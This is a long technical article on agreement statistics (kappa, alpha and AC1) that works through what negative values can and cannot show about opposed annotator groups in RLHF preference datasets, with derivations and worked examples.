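# What negative agreement statistics reveal about opposed groups of annotators

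## Agreement coefficients and what a value below zero says

Agreement coefficients compare how often people labelling the same items choose matching labels with how often they would match by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the chance level gives 0, and a negative value means that the labels matched less often than chance predicts. Psychologists and content analysts developed the best-known versions from the 1950s onward, mostly to decide whether a set of labels was good enough to use. Developers of language models now apply them to judgments about which answer is better, where people can have real reasons to differ. A negative value there might mean that some annotators want the opposite of what others want, rather than that they worked carelessly.

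### Preference datasets and reward models

A preference dataset records which of two or more responses to the same prompt annotators prefer. In the usual format, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each record holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The same work warns against treating these labels like the answers in a mathematics dataset. People make these judgments under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. The basic record also does not identify the annotator. Measuring agreement requires several labels on the same pair of responses, and studying particular annotators also requires their identifiers.

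Developers use the dataset to train a reward model, a model that gives each response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$,

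$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training as minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the dataset. The loss on a record is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower.

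This formula uses a single function $r$ for all raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, state the underlying assumption that each pair of responses has one stable probability that people prefer the first, and that disagreement among raters is noise around that value. Agreement coefficients are the standard first check on the amount of disagreement. It will take longer to settle whether they can also identify the kind of disagreement.

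### Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of agreement because some matches occur by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a task in which 95 percent of the items belong to one of two categories. Two coders who labelled at random in those proportions would match on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ of the items, so even an observed agreement of 90 percent is slightly worse than chance.

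The correction for chance takes the same form in both kappas. Write $A_o$ for the observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement expected by chance. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and the numerator is the improvement the raters achieved. If they agreed less often than expected by chance, the numerator is negative and so is the coefficient.

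What differs is the model of chance. Cohen's kappa applies to two raters and takes chance from each rater's own marginals, that is, from how often each of them uses each label. If $p_1(k)$ and $p_2(k)$ are the shares of items to which the two raters give label $k$, then

$$A_e = \sum_k p_1(k)\,p_2(k).$$

Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters, with the same number of labels on every item. It takes chance from the pooled marginals, the share $p(k)$ of all labels that are $k$, whoever gave them:

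$$A_e = \sum_k p(k)^2.$$

Observed agreement also needs a new definition, since three raters can agree in part. For each item one counts the pairs of raters who gave the same label and divides by the number of possible pairs. If $c$ raters judge item $i$ and $n_{ik}$ of them choose label $k$, the agreement on that item is

$$\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1),$$

and $A_o$ is the average over items. Three raters who split two to one agree in one pair out of three, so that item counts 1/3. The name is an accident of history: Artstein and Poesio point out that Fleiss in fact generalised an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and not Cohen's kappa. For two raters the difference in marginals has a predictable effect. Chance agreement from pooled marginals is never lower than chance agreement from individual ones, so Fleiss' kappa is never higher than Cohen's, and the two coincide when both raters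 use the labels equally often.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Compare the labels on each item two at a time, and call the share of mismatches $D_o$, the observed disagreement. The share of mismatches that chance alone would produce is $D_e$, the expected disagreement. Alpha is what remains of 1 after subtracting their ratio:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Its model of chance uses pooled marginals, as Fleiss' kappa does, but with a correction for small samples. Imagine all $n$ labels in one urn. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn from the urn differ, and the draws are *without replacement*, because a label cannot be compared with itself. With two possible labels, which occur $n_0$ and $n_1$ times, that probability is $2n_0n_1/[n(n-1)]$. Two raters who differ on $d$ of their $n/2$ items have an observed disagreement of $2d/n$. Dividing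 one by the other gives the short formula in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,d}{n_0\,n_1}.$$

Alpha can also be computed when items have different numbers of labels, as is common in preference data. Items with only one label are excluded because there is nothing to compare that label with. If most response pairs in a dataset have only one judge, alpha may therefore be based on a small and possibly unusual fraction of the records.

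Krippendorff's guide gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six. Meg uses the label 1 twice and Owen uses it four times, so their twenty labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s. Alpha is $1 - (19 \times 4)/(14 \times 6) = 0.095$, so 60 percent agreement is barely better than chance in this case.

At the other extreme, suppose two raters judge ten pairs of responses, labeling each pair "first" or "second" according to which response they prefer. One rater chooses "first" on pairs 1 to 5 and "second" on pairs 6 to 10. The other does the reverse. Each rater has used each label five times, and they have not agreed on any pair.

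Observed agreement is 0. By Cohen's method, chance agreement is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and so

$$\kappa = \frac{0 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = -1.$$

Fleiss' kappa is also $-1$, because the marginals are the same for both raters. For alpha there are 20 labels, ten of each kind, and ten disagreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{19 \times 10}{10 \times 10} = -0.9.$$

With ten pairs of labels in perfect opposition, Krippendorff's alpha is $-0.9$ rather than $-1$ because its chance baseline assumes that labels are drawn without replacement. Once one "first" is drawn, 9 of the remaining 19 labels are "first" and 10 are "second", so chance disagreement is 10/19, or about 0.53, instead of 0.5. Total disagreement therefore exceeds chance by slightly less. The correction shrinks as the data grow, and with a thousand pairs in perfect opposition, alpha is $-0.999$.

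| | Meg and Owen | Opposed raters |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.60 | 0 |
| Chance agreement, own marginals | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.091 | −1 |
| Chance agreement, pooled marginals | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.05 | −1 |
| Chance agreement, pooled, without replacement | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.095 | −0.9 |

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among such measures, describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label every item with unordered categories. Both columns of the table are counterexamples. The two coefficients differ little in large datasets whose raters have similar marginals, but the formulas alone can account for some of the difference between a kappa of $-0.05$ in one dataset and an alpha of $-0.02$ in another.

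These coefficients can be calculated at two levels. A *pairwise coefficient* measures agreement between two particular annotators on the items that both judged. A *pooled coefficient*, usually Fleiss' kappa or alpha, is a single number over all annotators, and dataset papers tend to report this one. In the ten-pair example the two levels are the same because there are only two raters. With fifty annotators, the pooled coefficient can differ greatly from the pairwise ones.

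### What statisticians have made of negative values

James interprets a negative kappa as "systematic disagreement". Others are much less willing to interpret it. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text on a University of York site, says that an inverse relationship between two sets of answers makes kappa negative, but that only values between 0 and 1 have any useful meaning. Kvålseth (2015) argues in *Measurement of Interobserver Disagreement* that negative kappas may be entirely misleading, partly because they have no fixed lower limit, and proposes separate measures of disagreement to replace them.

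Part of this reluctance comes from the coefficients' original purpose. A content analyst wants to know whether the labels are reliable. Zero already means that they are not, so there is little reason to ask how far below zero a value lies. Krippendorff's 2011 guide accordingly gives alpha's range, for questions of reliability, as 0 to 1. He attributes departures from that range to sampling errors and systematic disagreement.

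Sampling error and systematic disagreement can both make an agreement coefficient negative, but they are very different things to find in a preference dataset. Sampling error is chance variation in a small sample. Two raters who tossed coins over ten pairs would match on fewer than five about 38 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa would then be negative although neither rater had any preference. Systematic disagreement follows a repeatable pattern, so a second batch of items would show it again. The opposed raters above are the purest case, provided they would behave the same way on the next ten pairs.

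Krippendorff's alpha does not measure systematic and random disagreement separately. His *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) notes that most reliability measures do not distinguish kinds of disagreement. It adds a measure of each kind, to be read alongside alpha, extending to unordered categories what he had proposed for numerical ratings in 1970. He wanted to help researchers write better coding instructions and to warn them of two kinds of error. The extra measures would be of little use if the sign of alpha were enough to tell systematic from random disagreement.

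### Why the kind of disagreement matters to a learner

For machine learning, the distinction can matter more than the size of the coefficient. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) argued this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, using a simulation. Their field treated a kappa of 0.8 as a guarantee of good data and 0.67 as tolerable. Nobody can check such a rule on real data, because the true labels are unknown, so they generated 3,000 items, each with one of five known labels and one feature from which a learner could predict it. They corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, making 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1, and repeated this for eight strengths of the link between feature and label. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

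When the coders' mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test data. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so the network learned the real relationship even at very low kappas.

The result reversed when the simulated coder overused one label. The network learned the overuse too, so it looked better than it was when tested against labels with the same bias. This inflation appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the link between feature and label was very strong, but it appeared at values the field accepted when the link was moderate or strong, and it could appear above 0.8 when the link was weak. Using alpha instead of kappa made no marked difference. The size of the coefficient therefore does not reliably show whether the data will mislead.

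The simulation is limited because it gave every item one correct label and included no coders from groups with their own preferences, so any patterned disagreement was contamination. In preference data, the pattern may reflect what a group of people wants, and later work has moved toward keeping it. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while preserving systematic disagreements. On synthetic data, the model recovers the true labels better than traditional aggregation does.

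A reward model will tend to learn the pattern, whether one considers it good or bad. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a Bradley-Terry calculation in which people are evenly split over two responses, but a fifth of the judgments come from raters whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the first. The overall probability of choosing the first response moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted difference in scores moves from 0 to about 0.12. More labels of the same kind will not shrink this effect, only make the estimate of 0.53 more precise. The figures are illustrative, and the cause they propose, strain on the raters during the work, is a hypothesis they have yet to test, but the arithmetic holds for any persistent bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also disputes the view that inconsistencies in preference data average out at scale, arguing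 that some may depend systematically on the conditions of the judgment.

Reidsma and Carletta also suggested looking for patterns by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are related. Random errors should leave no relation. The test doesn't work for the most common kind of preference data, which has only two labels. Every disagreement then consists of one "first" and one "second", so the two annotators' labels on those items are perfectly opposed whether they hold different views or label at random. Other evidence is needed, such as whether the same annotators disagree again on new items of the same kind.

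The sign of an agreement coefficient alone is an unreliable guide to whether raters are opposed. Inferring opposition from a negative coefficient assumes that random error only pulls agreement down toward chance and that only opposition can push it below. The inference looks sound for the two raters and ten pairs above, but a coefficient can fall below zero when nobody holds opposed preferences. Annotators can also divide into firmly opposed groups while the pooled coefficient stays at zero or above.

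## How far below zero a coefficient can fall when annotators are opposed

Two raters who never agree bring Fleiss' kappa down to −1, but adding a third rater makes that value impossible. With only two labels, at least two of any three raters must agree on every item. The more raters there are, the closer the lowest possible value is to zero. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the range of Fleiss' kappa as −1 to 1, although it describes the coefficient as a measure for more than two raters. Someone who relies on that range will mistake a value of −0.1 from ten annotators for a trivial departure from chance, when it is almost the lowest value ten annotators can produce.

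### The lower limit for a fixed panel

Suppose the same $c$ raters judge every item, and write $v_i(k)$ for the share of them who give item $i$ the label $k$. In terms of these shares, the agreement on that item is

$$\frac{c\sum_k v_i(k)^2 - 1}{c-1}.$$

Observed agreement $A_o$ is the average of this quantity over items, so it depends on the average of the squared vote shares. Chance agreement $A_e$ depends on the square of the average vote shares. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the gap between the two is the variance. If $V$ is the variance of the vote shares across items, added up over the labels, the average of $\sum_k v_i(k)^2$ equals $A_e + V$. Putting this into the formula for kappa gives

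$$\kappa = \frac{1}{c-1}\left(\frac{cV}{1-A_e} - 1\right).$$

A variance cannot be negative, so kappa reaches its minimum of $-1/(c-1)$ when $V = 0$, which happens when every item splits in the same proportions. For example, if four raters split two against two on every item, two of their six pairs agree. Each of the two labels gets half the ratings, so chance agreement is 1/2 and kappa is $(1/3 - 1/2)/(1/2) = -1/3$.

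Kappa is negative when the vote splits are more alike across items than they would be if the raters tossed coins. With coin tosses, the vote shares would still vary from item to item by luck, so $V$ would be about $(1-A_e)/c$ and kappa would be about zero. The formula does not depend on which raters were on which side.

An odd number of raters cannot divide evenly between two labels. Five raters who split three to two on every item have a coefficient of $-1/4$ if the majority always picks "first". In a preference dataset the order of the two responses is often arbitrary, so the majority should pick each label about half the time. The share for "first" is then either 3/5 or 2/5, which makes $V$ equal to $1/(2c^2)$ and raises the minimum to $-1/c$.

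| Raters on the panel | Lower limit, any marginals | Lower limit, two labels used equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| 10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Nearly the same limits hold for Krippendorff's alpha when every rater labels every item. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments with unstated premises, reports both coefficients for batches labelled by three people. They differ only in the third decimal place, because of alpha's small-sample correction. With $N$ items, this correction multiplies the lower limit by $1 - 1/N$, which explains the −0.9 that two opposed raters produced on ten pairs of responses.

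Only groups of equal, or nearly equal, size bring a panel to its limit. Take a panel with $a$ raters in one group and $b$ in the other, who make no errors and disagree across groups on everything. Each group prefers "first" on half the items. Every pair within a group matches, no pair across groups does, and counting the pairs gives

$$\kappa = \frac{(a-b)^2 - c}{c(c-1)}.$$

The pooled coefficient is negative only if the difference in size between the two opposed groups is less than the square root of the number of raters. With ten raters, a split of six to four gives −0.07 and a split of seven to three gives +0.07, so the coefficient can be positive even when three raters want the exact opposite of what the other seven want.

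### Raters drawn from a large pool

In many annotation projects, each item is rated by a few people from a large pool, and the raters vary from item to item. In *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters*, Moss (2024) distinguishes these designs from those with fixed raters, and notes that most uses of Fleiss' kappa implicitly treat the ratings as exchangeable, meaning that it doesn't matter who gave them.

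Let $\pi_i$ be the share of the whole pool that would choose "first" on item $i$. Two people drawn at random match on that item with probability $\pi_i^2 + (1-\pi_i)^2$. Averaging over items, subtracting chance agreement and dividing by its complement gives

$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\pi_i)}{\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average of $\pi_i$. The numerator is a variance again, but this time nothing is subtracted from it. Over many items the pooled coefficient therefore cannot be negative, whatever the annotators want and however many of them judge each item. Sampling error can still make an estimate negative, as *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* notes of intraclass correlations, a closely related family of measures whose true values lie between 0 and 1.

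The result holds only for a large pool because nobody judges the same item twice. If a project assigns annotators at random from a pool of $M$ people, the lower limit for the expected agreement is $-1/(M-1)$, the same as for a panel of $M$. A dataset with two labels per item from a pool of a hundred people therefore belongs in the last row of the table above, with a limit of −0.01. The first row, with a limit of −1, applies only if the same two people judged every item.

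Now divide a large pool into two exactly opposed groups, with shares $p$ and $1-p$. If each group prefers "first" on half the items and nobody makes errors, $\pi_i$ is $p$ on half the items and $1-p$ on the others. Its variance is $(p - 1/2)^2$, the denominator is 1/4, and so

$$\kappa = (2p-1)^2.$$

The next table compares these values with those for a fixed panel of ten. The last column applies Landis and Koch's 1977 verbal scale, which remains common, although Safak (2020) calls it arbitrary in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*.

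| Sizes of the opposed groups | Fixed panel of ten | Large pool | Usual label for the large-pool value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | −0.11 | 0 | slight |
| 60/40 | −0.07 | 0.04 | slight |
| 70/30 | 0.07 | 0.16 | slight |
| 80/20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | fair |
| 90/10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | substantial |

When annotators split evenly into two opposed groups, the coefficient is the same as if they had labeled by flipping coins. When only a tenth of them want the opposite of what the rest want, the dataset is still rated as having "substantial agreement".

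A kappa of 0.16 can also arise when there are no groups. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* calculates that two observers who are each correct with probability $q$ agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, since they match when both are right or both are wrong. If all annotators share one preference and each reports it correctly 70 percent of the time, they match on 58 percent of the items, and kappa is again 0.16. In both cases each vote on an item goes to the more popular response with probability 0.7, independently of the others, so the vote counts follow the same distribution. Telling opposed groups from careless annotators therefore requires a record of who cast each vote, however many items there are.

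### What the pairwise coefficients add

Errors move the pooled coefficient closer to zero but leave a clear pattern in the pairwise coefficients. Suppose each annotator has a 90 percent chance of giving the label their own group prefers. Two members of the same group then match with probability $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. If annotators use both labels equally often, the kappa for this pair is $(0.82 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64$. Members of opposite groups match only when exactly one of them makes an error, which happens with probability 0.18, so their kappa is −0.64.

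A panel of five against five contains 20 pairs within groups and 25 across them. When all raters have the same marginals, the pooled coefficient is simply the average of the pairwise ones:

$$\frac{20 \times 0.64 - 25 \times 0.64}{45} \approx -0.07.$$

None of the 45 pairs has a true value near −0.07. The average is slightly negative only because there are slightly more pairs across groups than within them. In a large pool with an even split, the two kinds of pair are equally common and the average is zero.

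So opposed groups do not always produce a negative pooled value, and a negative value does not establish that they exist. In two example datasets, four raters, A, B, C and D, again split two against two on every item. In the first, A and B always side together against C and D. Two of the six pairwise coefficients are then 1 and the other four are −1, so their average is −1/3. In the second, the alliances rotate: A sides with B on a third of the items, with C on another third and with D on the rest. Every pair now matches on a third of the items, so every pairwise coefficient is −1/3. The pooled value is the same as in the first dataset, although there are no opposed groups. Real annotators would hardly rotate so neatly, but the example is enough to show that a negative pooled value is possible without opposed groups.

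A dataset of scores rather than choices shows how much a pooled value can conceal and how a pairwise value can mislead. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators scored the output of eight systems on 290 prompts. Krippendorff's alpha for all three was 0.014, with a 95 percent interval from −0.011 to 0.039, which looks like chance. One pair had an alpha of −0.109, but their scores had a positive correlation of 0.17, so they tended, weakly, to rate the same outputs higher. The three annotators used different parts of the scale, with average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and alpha counts such differences as disagreement. A negative pairwise value can help identify which annotators to examine, but it needs the same scrutiny as a pooled value.

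Two people who are firmly opposed on one kind of item can also have a positive pairwise coefficient. Suppose two groups want opposite labels on the 30 percent of items that are about politics and agree on everything else. If nobody makes errors, a pair from opposite groups matches on 70 percent of the items and has a kappa of 0.4. On the political items alone, the same pair has a kappa of −1. If the groups are equal in size and the pool is large, the pooled coefficient over all items is 0.7, which many projects would be glad to report. The opposition is visible only when the coefficients are calculated separately for each kind of item.

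### Other ways of averaging over many raters

Fleiss' kappa averages over pairs of raters, and another way of combining many raters might expose the groups. Moss contrasts pairwise measures with consensus measures such as Hubert's kappa, which counts an item as agreed only if every rater chose the same label. He considers this too harsh for many purposes, because a single dissenter makes the disagreement complete. He instead measures disagreement on each item as the share of raters who didn't choose the most common label. If seven of ten raters choose one label, two a second and one a third, the disagreement is 1 by Hubert's measure and 0.3 by Moss's.

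The choice greatly affects the lower limit. Take the error-free panel of five against five, with both labels used equally often. Hubert's kappa is about −0.002, because the panel is never unanimous but ten coin tosses almost never would be either, so the panel does hardly worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa is −0.11. Moss's measure counts the raters who dissent from the most common label. Half of this panel always does, whereas coin tosses would leave about 38 percent in the minority, so the coefficient is $1 - 0.5/0.377 = -0.33$.

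That value is more clearly negative for the same ten people, so negative values from different coefficients cannot be compared directly. But when the split is seven against three, Moss's measure gives +0.20. All these coefficients use only the number of votes for each label on each item, so they cannot distinguish a minority with the same members on every item from one whose members change.

### The lower limit for a single pair

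Cohen's kappa can reach −1 only if both raters use just two labels and assign each to half the items. With other marginals, the minimum is closer to zero. For example, if both raters choose the longer response on 80 percent of the items, they must both choose it on at least 60 percent. Chance agreement, $A_e$, is 0.68, so kappa cannot fall below $(0.6 - 0.68)/0.32 = -0.25$. The University of York text gives the minimum as $-A_e/(1-A_e)$, which would be −2.1 here, but reaching that value would require the raters never to agree, which is impossible with these marginals.

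Safak derives the exact limit. Find the label for which the product of the two raters' shares is largest, and call those shares $f$ and $g$. The smallest possible agreement is

$$A_{\min} = \max(0,\; f + g - 1),$$

and putting it in place of $A_o$ gives the lowest possible kappa. His examples include two pairs of raters working with three labels. Both pairs disagree as much as their marginals permit, yet one has a kappa of −0.43 and the other −0.29.

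Kvålseth's correction for this dependence replaces negative kappas with a coefficient that reaches −1 at the greatest possible disagreement, whatever the marginals. He adds a weighted version for ordered categories and separate coefficients for individual categories. Safak's later score has the same lower limit. When agreement is below chance, it equals

$$-\frac{A_e - A_o}{A_e - A_{\min}},$$

the shortfall from chance as a fraction of the largest shortfall possible.

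The correction can matter for opposed groups. Suppose one group prefers the longer response on nine items out of ten and the shorter one on the tenth, while the other group has the opposite preference on every item. Fidelity is again 0.9. If the labels are "longer" and "shorter", two people from opposite groups still match on 18 percent of the items, but chance agreement is now only about 0.30 because their marginals are so different. Their kappa is −0.16 instead of −0.64. Safak's score is −0.39, and two people from the same group have a kappa of +0.39, so the correction restores the symmetry between agreement within a group and opposition between groups.

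When annotators choose between two responses, a simpler remedy is to label each choice by a randomly assigned position, "first" or "second". The annotators match as often as before, but the marginals move to about one half and kappa returns to −0.64. A shared taste for long answers then counts as real agreement instead of being discounted, which is usually desirable when studying preferences.

Rescaling can mislead when one label is rare. Two raters who each use a label on 5 percent of the items, and never on the same items, still agree on 90 percent. Chance agreement is 90.5 percent, so kappa is −0.05, only slightly below chance. Safak's rescaled score is −1, the same as for total opposition. He describes the score as a measure of "intent-to-agree", but that description fits poorly for raters who agree this often. Cohen judged the complexities of kappa's lower limit to be "of primarily academic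 interest". They matter more to someone looking for opposed annotators, but a rescaled value is safe to interpret only alongside the observed agreement.

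## Ruling out negative values that do not come from opposed preferences

A negative coefficient can come from a small sample, a rarely used label or a mistake in the data file. It makes sense to check for these first because they are quicker to test than whether opposed groups exist.

### Sampling error

Raters with no preferences at all will still get a negative coefficient about half the time. How far it falls depends on the amount of data. If $c$ raters toss coins over $N$ pairs of responses, the standard error of Fleiss' kappa is about

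$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N\,c\,(c-1)}}.$$

Two raters need to judge about 1,500 pairs before a kappa of −0.05 falls outside the range that coin tosses produce 95 percent of the time. Five raters need only about 150. Fleiss' kappa is also biased slightly downward. When $n$ labels are assigned to the items at random, its average is $-1/(n-1)$ rather than zero. This is about −0.05 for two raters and ten pairs, but negligible for thousands of pairs. Krippendorff's small-sample correction removes this bias from alpha.

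The formula assumes a true value of zero, so it can test for random labeling but cannot supply a confidence interval. Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that researchers have systematically misused such a formula to construct confidence intervals. The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new sample by redrawing from the existing one. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) gives the steps. The procedure draws as many items as the dataset contains, with replacement, keeping all the labels on an item together, and computes the coefficient for this new sample. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

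In their simulations with 200 items, these intervals contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time. Coverage was lower with fewer items or only three raters. The simulations did not directly test coefficients near zero, because all the true values lay between 0.40 and 0.93.

Confidence intervals for alpha depend on which bootstrap the software uses. Krippendorff's own algorithm, which macros for SAS and SPSS implement, redraws pairs of labels instead of whole items and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. Zapf and colleagues found that, with 100 items, its 95 percent intervals typically contained the true value only about 60 percent of the time. In *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, Hughes (2022) tested a version that redraws whole items but still keeps the expected disagreement fixed. It did well when alpha was small and badly when alpha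 was large.

Recomputing the expected disagreement each time helped, but coverage stayed too low in his datasets of 4 to 16 items because redrawing so few items produces many duplicates. He recommends a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. For a twelve-item example of Krippendorff's, the customary bootstrap gives an interval from 0.46 to 1.00, while the jackknife gives one from 0.23 to 0.95. The bootstrap is well suited to a slightly negative alpha from thousands of response pairs, but one from a pilot study with a dozen pairs needs the jackknife or, better, more data.

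If several response pairs share a prompt, the bootstrap should redraw whole prompts with all their pairs. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had two tax law experts check what a language model had extracted from Italian court decisions. Their bootstrap redraws whole decisions with all the legal issues in them.

Such an interval accounts for variation from new items but not from new annotators. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the three annotators differed so much that no number of items would be enough for them to rank the eight systems reliably. A reliable ranking would take 27 annotators.

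### Rare labels and the kappa paradox

The legal study also contains a negative coefficient between two experts who usually agreed. They scored the form of 28 summaries from 1 to 5, gave identical scores to 78.6 percent of them, and never differed by more than one point. Their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was still −0.11.

The average scores, 4.86 and 4.93, leave only one possible set of answers. Both experts gave 5 to 22 summaries. On four others the first expert gave 4 and the second gave 5, and on the remaining two it was the other way round. Chance agreement is therefore

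$$\frac{24}{28}\times\frac{26}{28} + \frac{4}{28}\times\frac{2}{28} = 0.806,$$

slightly more than the observed 0.786, and kappa is $(0.786 - 0.806)/(1 - 0.806) = -0.11$. The weights make no difference because only two neighbouring scores occur.

The coefficient is negative because the experts never gave a 4 to the same summary. But if one expert's four lower scores and the other's two had been assigned to summaries at random, there would have been no overlap 73 percent of the time. If both experts had given a 4 to just one of the summaries they both gave a 5, raw agreement would have been the same and kappa would have been +0.13.

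Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Kappa measures whether raters agree on *which* items deserve the rare label, and these 28 summaries provide almost no evidence of that. When the same experts judged whether the model had stated a legal issue at the right level of generality, they agreed exactly on only 64.3 percent of cases. But their weighted kappa was higher, at 0.40 or 0.48 depending on the weights, because they used more of the scale.

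When two labels are used equally often, chance agreement is 50 percent, so a negative coefficient means that fewer than half the comparisons match. If a pooled coefficient is negative although raw agreement is well above 50 percent, the labels must be skewed. The test is to count how often raters gave the rare label to the same item and compare that with the number expected by chance.

Gwet's AC1 is a common remedy. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* sets out. For two labels, this term is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the pooled share of one label. It never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as one label becomes rare, while kappa's chance term grows toward 1. For the 28 summaries, AC1's chance term is 0.19 and AC1 is 0.74. Piccioli and colleagues report 0.98 for the weighted version, AC2, which counts a one-point difference on their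 five-point scale as 94 percent agreement.

A high AC1 is weak evidence of shared judgment. Two raters who each choose the same label at random 95 percent of the time have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of about 0.90. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85 for a question to which annotators answered yes only 11.8 percent of the time. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore warns against comparing the two coefficients or applying Landis and Koch's verbal scale to AC1. Here, a high AC1 is useful only for ruling out widespread opposition when raw agreement is also high and kappa is slightly negative.

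When annotators choose between two responses whose letters are assigned arbitrarily, both labels occur about equally often. AC1 then nearly equals Fleiss' kappa, so it adds no information. The paradox remains a risk when some labels are much more common than others, as can happen with labels such as "tie" or "unsafe", or when the stronger system is always in the same column.

### Annotators who use the labels differently

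Fleiss' kappa and alpha take chance from the pooled marginals, as if all raters used the labels equally often. When they do not, the coefficient can be negative even though their answers are unrelated or weakly in agreement. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the two-rater formulas for chance from pooled and from individual marginals. If the raters say yes with frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, subtracting one formula from the other gives

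$$A_e^{\text{pooled}} - A_e^{\text{own}} = \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{2}.$$

If two raters answer independently, one saying yes to 96 percent of the items and the other to 43 percent, their Cohen's kappa is 0 and their Fleiss' kappa is about −0.33.

Something close to this happened in *COBIAS* (Govil, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which asked three annotators whether a language model had inserted blanks into stereotyped sentences at suitable places for adding context. Fleiss' kappa was −0.08. One annotator said yes 95.8 percent of the time, and the published vote counts imply that the other two averaged about 43 percent.

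In those counts, the annotators agreed on 48.8 percent of comparisons, while the pooled marginals give an expected agreement of 52.4 percent. Using each annotator's own marginals instead lowers expected agreement to at most 46.3 percent and raises the coefficient to about +0.05 or more. One annotator's greater readiness to say yes was therefore enough to make the coefficient negative.

Govil and colleagues then interviewed the annotators and found that they had followed different rules. The annotator who nearly always said yes required only that the completed sentence be linguistically correct. Another wanted the added context to reflect real situations, and the third wanted the new sentence to follow strictly from the old one. Two other annotators, both from human-computer interaction, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 on a sample, which the paper attributes to their shared background. The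 original annotators disagreed systematically, but they disagreed about what the question meant, and clearer instructions might have removed much of the disagreement.

Rare labels and different thresholds can occur together. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge whether responses were safe. On requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, alpha was between −0.01 and −0.04 in all six languages, although raw agreement was 74 to 79 percent. The paper attributes such gaps to the dominance of one label, but it also reports that one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled most of the English responses unsafe. A single strict judge can account for much of a negative value. If one of six judges labeled every response unsafe and the rest labeled every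 response safe, raw agreement would be 67 percent and Fleiss' kappa would be −0.20, the lowest value six raters can produce.

Correcting for annotators' own marginals is safe only when the labels are arbitrary. If the labels are "longer" and "shorter", a difference in marginals may itself reflect a preference, and correcting for it would hide part of the opposition the analyst is looking for.

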